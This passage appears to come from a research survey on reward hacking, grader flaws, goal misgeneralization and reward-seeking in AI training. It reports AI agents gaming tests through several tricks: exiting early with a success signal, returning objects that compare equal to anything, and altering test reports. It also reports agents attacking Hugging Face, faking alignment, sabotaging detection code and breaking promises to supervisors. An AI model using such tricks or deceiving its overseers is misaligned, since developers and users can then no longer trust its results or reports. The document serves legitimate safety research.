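A better check can't help a model that has no honest way to pass. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave agents nine programming problems with known defects, most of which made the tests reject some valid solutions. Some agents had a tool for reporting a defect, some had a written policy against editing tests or storing expected answers, and some had both. Across eight models, with 360 runs under each condition, the rates of gaming were:

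| What the agent had | Runs with gaming |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both, six of the eight models stopped gaming, and the other two, both Gemini models, accounted for all the remaining cases. The agents solved about as many problems as before, so they weren't using reports to avoid work. One sentence in the prompt telling them not to game the tests reduced the rate only to 16.9%.

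The reports were also useful for repairing tasks, because 153 of the 154 identified the real defect. A language model that read the agents' visible reasoning found signs of the defect in 38% of runs, and adding the reports raised this to 48%. Agents seldom mentioned the defect in their final answer, although they could always have done so.

This fits the ImpossibleBench finding that some models cheated much less when they could hand a task back to a person. But the sample was small, with nine problems from one benchmark, and Gomez included only models that had gamed at least 8% of runs in an initial test. The instructions also told agents that reporting a defect is always better than gaming the tests, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of being told to use it.

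OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes of the July incident. In response, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that score how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Setting the reward for stopping is difficult. Suppose success earns 1, stopping earns 0.3 and a failed attempt earns nothing. An agent that expects to succeed 2% of the time does best to stop immediately, even though laboratories want to buy tasks with that pass rate. The reward for stopping therefore has to depend on whether the task is broken, which the developer may not know. The developer could include some deliberately broken tasks, though an agent might learn to recognise them.

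Scoring how an agent worked also gives it another target to game. OpenAI found that many of the agents in the July incident already had the right answers but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would check how they got those answers. They had read a public version of the grader, but OpenAI's own version had no such check, so the extra attacks couldn't have raised their scores.

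### A grader that received the wrong input

A sound grader can still cause trouble if the surrounding software gives it the wrong data. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed such a bug in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. Graders for several released models had been able to read the models' chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI tries to prevent this because a model that earns rewards for its reasoning may learn to leave out signs of misbehaviour. A new automatic scan of past training runs found the bug. OpenAI saw no clear evidence that the bug had made the models' reasoning less informative, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

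Redwood Research, which saw an early draft of the analysis and mostly agreed with it, reports in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that a grader that accidentally received chain-of-thought reasoning scored 1.5% of the attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. A similar mistake at Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three models. Ordinary software checks can catch this kind of error by recording what each grader receives and comparing it with what the grader is supposed to receive.

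### From small models to frontier training

Laboratories have had some of the same problems with their largest models. In 2025 OpenAI reported that an agent in training had found two ways to game nearly all of its training environments. This suggests that the environments shared a weakness, so checking each task separately may not be enough.

The reasoning behind some results on small models applies at any size. False positives raise a large model's score just as they raise a small one's, and Moya and colleagues' proof about training records doesn't depend on the model. The numbers may not hold for larger models, including Li and colleagues' finding that auditing 20% of passing attempts was enough. A larger model can find triggers that a smaller one would never produce, though a laboratory can also afford better graders.

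The research also relies heavily on one family of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a version of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. One Qwen model improved by 21 percentage points on a mathematics test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29 points with correct ones. Random rewards helped other families of models much less. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen the test questions.

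Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how grader errors affect training on long tasks in which agents use tools. Graders may be least reliable on such tasks, since SpecBench found its largest gaps between visible and held-out test scores on long programs.

Laboratories don't generally publish their training environments or the error rates of their graders. Even the companies that sell environments often don't know how their customers use them. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report how often a grader wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects a model's own answers, at the start and end of training. A laboratory could publish those figures without revealing its tasks.

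OpenAI also has not disclosed how much reinforcement learning it used, which makes it hard to apply the results of small experiments to large models. Redwood Research says OpenAI withheld the figure because it is commercially sensitive. A grader that scored only 1.5% of the attempts could still matter, because Redwood Research thinks that even a tiny fraction of such a training run could involve more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on how quickly training makes a model's reasoning less informative.

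## Whether a correct objective produces the intended behaviour

Audits, stricter graders and safe ways to stop all help the score match the task. Even a perfect match does not guarantee the intended behaviour, because training scores only what a system does in the situations that come up during training. The programmer writes the objective, but the policy is found by search, and very different policies can earn the same score.

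### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent trained on a correct reward can still learn unintended behaviour. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. That reward is correct if the designer wants the agent to get the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

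This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal. In specification gaming, the agent scores high despite a bad result, but here both the score and the result are bad. A designer could therefore use the original reward to detect the fault, but only by calculating it on levels where the coin has moved.

Training gave the agent no reason to prefer the intended rule, because "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same 10 points on every training level. Going right was apparently easier to learn. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, so most of those coins were probably just in the agent's path.

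Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. If an agent that always runs right picks up 55% of the moved coins by accident, it misses about nine coins in 1,000 levels. It loses less than 1% of the reward, but a difference of about that size was enough for training to favour pursuing the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training also worked, even when coins were later placed anywhere.

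An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner, even after training in which the cheese's position varied within a small area there. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, was later offered a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward doesn't determine which choice is correct, because the designer never had to say whether colour or shape mattered.

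The learned goals differed even within one agent. The algorithm used on CoinRun trains a policy and a critic, which predicts future reward. The reward was for the coin, but the critic gave its highest values near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 tests, so the policy had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall.

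### Does reward become the goal?

AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued more generally, in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and isn't necessarily the agent's goal.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish in view, pick it up". The robot may later learn that the button produces the reward. Turner argues that this knowledge alone gives it no reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a plan that involved the button.

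Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, so it need not produce agents that pursue reward. If the rewarded object is the only red one, for example, training also selects for reaching red objects. CoinRun fits this well, since the agent ended up pursuing neither the reward nor the coin.

If Turner is right, designers should ask which behaviours a reward will strengthen rather than look for an objective that is safe to maximise, because the trained agent won't be trying to maximise it. Comparing returns, as in the example of the tile worth 2, shows which policy is best under the reward, but not necessarily which policy the agent will learn, because an algorithm can only strengthen behaviour that the agent has tried.

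Critics reply that training will favour pursuing reward whenever earning reward and doing the task require different actions. If 5 of 100 tasks have a grader that accepts only a wrong answer, an agent that always does the task earns 95 points, while an agent that does whatever it expects the grader to accept can earn 100. The type of algorithm may also matter. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about Turner's essay, cites the writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest candidates for such algorithms are programs that plan by searching for the moves with the highest predicted reward.

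Turner conceded in December 2025 that the original argument depended on an agent knowing nothing about reward early in training, whereas language models have already read about it. Training can therefore strengthen plans that refer to reward from the start. Turner now considers reward-pursuing models more likely than Turner did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one that would tamper with its reward rather than do its task. Turner doesn't count a program with stored test answers as evidence of such tampering, because the program is an unintended solution, not an attempt to change the reward signal.

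### When a flawed objective teaches more than the flaw

The CoinRun agent learned less than its designers intended from a correct reward. A model trained on a faulty reward can learn much more than how to exploit it. Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Emergent misalignment means that training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated ways.

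The researchers started with a model trained only to predict text and taught it tricks for gaming programming tests, either by training it on invented documents that described the tricks or by describing them in the prompt. One trick makes a program exit with a success signal before any test runs. Another returns an object that counts as equal to anything, and a third changes how the testing software reports its results. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, where these tricks worked.

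As expected, the model learned to use the tricks. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour that the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims while hiding its own. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also lists cooperation with malicious users among the effects. Safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

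When the researchers told the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable, it still gamed nearly all of them, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. They call this instruction inoculation prompting. A likely explanation is that models learn from their initial training text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that learns to cheat against instructions may pick up some of that conduct too. Permission may prevent this because the model is no longer breaking a rule.

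This is strong evidence that an objective doesn't determine what training teaches, because the models earned their rewards in the same way on the same tasks but behaved very differently elsewhere. The result is weaker evidence about how often ordinary training has such effects, because the researchers supplied the tricks and picked tasks where the tricks worked.

### Replications in 2026

Later experiments have reproduced the effect only some of the time. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a successful reproduction with publicly available models. Reinforcement learning with a language model as grader caused more misalignment than imitation training on a matched set of examples, and even rewards that seemed harmless caused it.

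Other results are less clear. One team repeated Anthropic's design with four open models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The models often learned to game the tests, but the wider misbehaviour varied greatly between models and runs. Much of it came from a single evaluation in which a model could frame a colleague. A second team trained two large models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on varied programming tasks with loopholes, without telling them about any tricks. Both models learned to game the tasks, but their scores on evaluations of wider misbehaviour barely changed.

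The second team's models had to discover the tricks themselves, which may explain the difference. Documents that describe "reward hacking" as one kind of behaviour could teach a model to treat it as a character trait, whereas a model that finds many tricks separately may learn only the tricks. The teams also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

Two models with the same training and about the same ability to find exploits can still differ widely in how often they use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of the new ones. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%.

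Inoculation also has limits. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether documents could replace the permissive prompt. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented gaming as compatible with good behaviour, then gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The documents didn't prevent wider misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment until certain cues appear in the context, so a model could pass an ordinary safety test and still be misaligned.

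### Measuring whether a model acts to please its grader

A model that games many tests may have learned a collection of tricks, or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call the second tendency reward-seeking. They wanted to measure it in models whose behaviour might look fine. If the grader rewards exactly what the developer intends, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developer's intentions.

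A model's reasoning sometimes reveals whether it is trying to follow the instruction or satisfy its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a model that was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and it may recognise an obvious conflict in the prompt as a test.

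The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents might say that OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. If the model then writes more of them, it may be trying to score well with the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like them, or the documents may have made it more likely to use them just by mentioning them.

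This problem appeared in early experiments. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would support EU law, and used list comprehensions. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the test couldn't identify which authority it was trying to please.

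The contrastive test puts two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader favours list comprehensions and the developer favours ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. If the model followed the developer instead, the rates would be reversed and the gap would be −50. If the documents only primed the model to use comprehensions, both copies would use them more often and the gap would be close to zero.

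To check the test, the researchers trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for the grader and leadership models, but the user model slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model.

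They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader's influence generally increased during the run, while the gaps between other authorities changed little. Another experiment used honesty in place of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

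| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any documents as in the 87% case. Learning that the leadership wanted honesty made little difference while the grader rewarded completion. Both versions predate safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

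Training on tasks with loopholes also increased the grader gap. Redwood Research supplied versions of GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to game programming tests. On short tasks, the gap for list comprehensions averaged 86 points in the GPT-OSS version, compared with 33 in the original. In the Kimi version it averaged 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

These results support Turner's critics on one point, because training made some models more responsive to what they believed the grader rewarded. They don't refute Turner's narrower prediction about tampering. Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that does what its grader rewards in order to achieve some other goal. The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run, mostly on simple programming tasks. A gap of zero would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have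 failed to absorb the documents or to recall them.

### Testing the trained system

A programmer who writes only the objective also needs to test what the search produces. How much testing this takes depends on the product. AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula could fail on unfamiliar workloads, but it has no behaviour outside scheduling. Training a language model changes a system that people will use for many other things, and even a taste for goblin metaphors spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. Four kinds of test cover most of the failures above:

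| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Change something that stayed the same in training, then calculate the original reward | A policy that learned a substitute for the goal, as in CoinRun |
| Test honesty, sabotage and other unrewarded behaviour before and after training, in chat and in agent tasks | Misbehaviour that spreads from a faulty grader |
| Repeat those tests with prompts and tools that resemble the training environment | Misbehaviour that appears only with certain cues |
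| Give copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the grader and the developer want | Good behaviour that depends on what the model believes the grader rewards |

For the second test, a control helps identify the cause. *Shallow Beliefs* trained other models on the same programming problems with the loopholes closed. If only the models trained with loopholes misbehave elsewhere, the loopholes are the likely cause.

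Moving the coin during training works for CoinRun because it penalises an agent that only runs right, but a similar remedy may not work for reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model can do the right thing in every new situation as long as it correctly predicts what the grader will reward, so adding more graded situations would not penalise it. Training on the safety tests has the same weakness, because they become part of the objective and can no longer serve as held-out tests.

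The contrastive test also takes resources that most programmers don't have. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each o3 version for the programming-style experiments alone. A company that supplies a grader for someone else's model can run tests like moving the coin and can check for wider misbehaviour, but it usually has to rely on the model's developer to find out whether the model is following the task or the grader.
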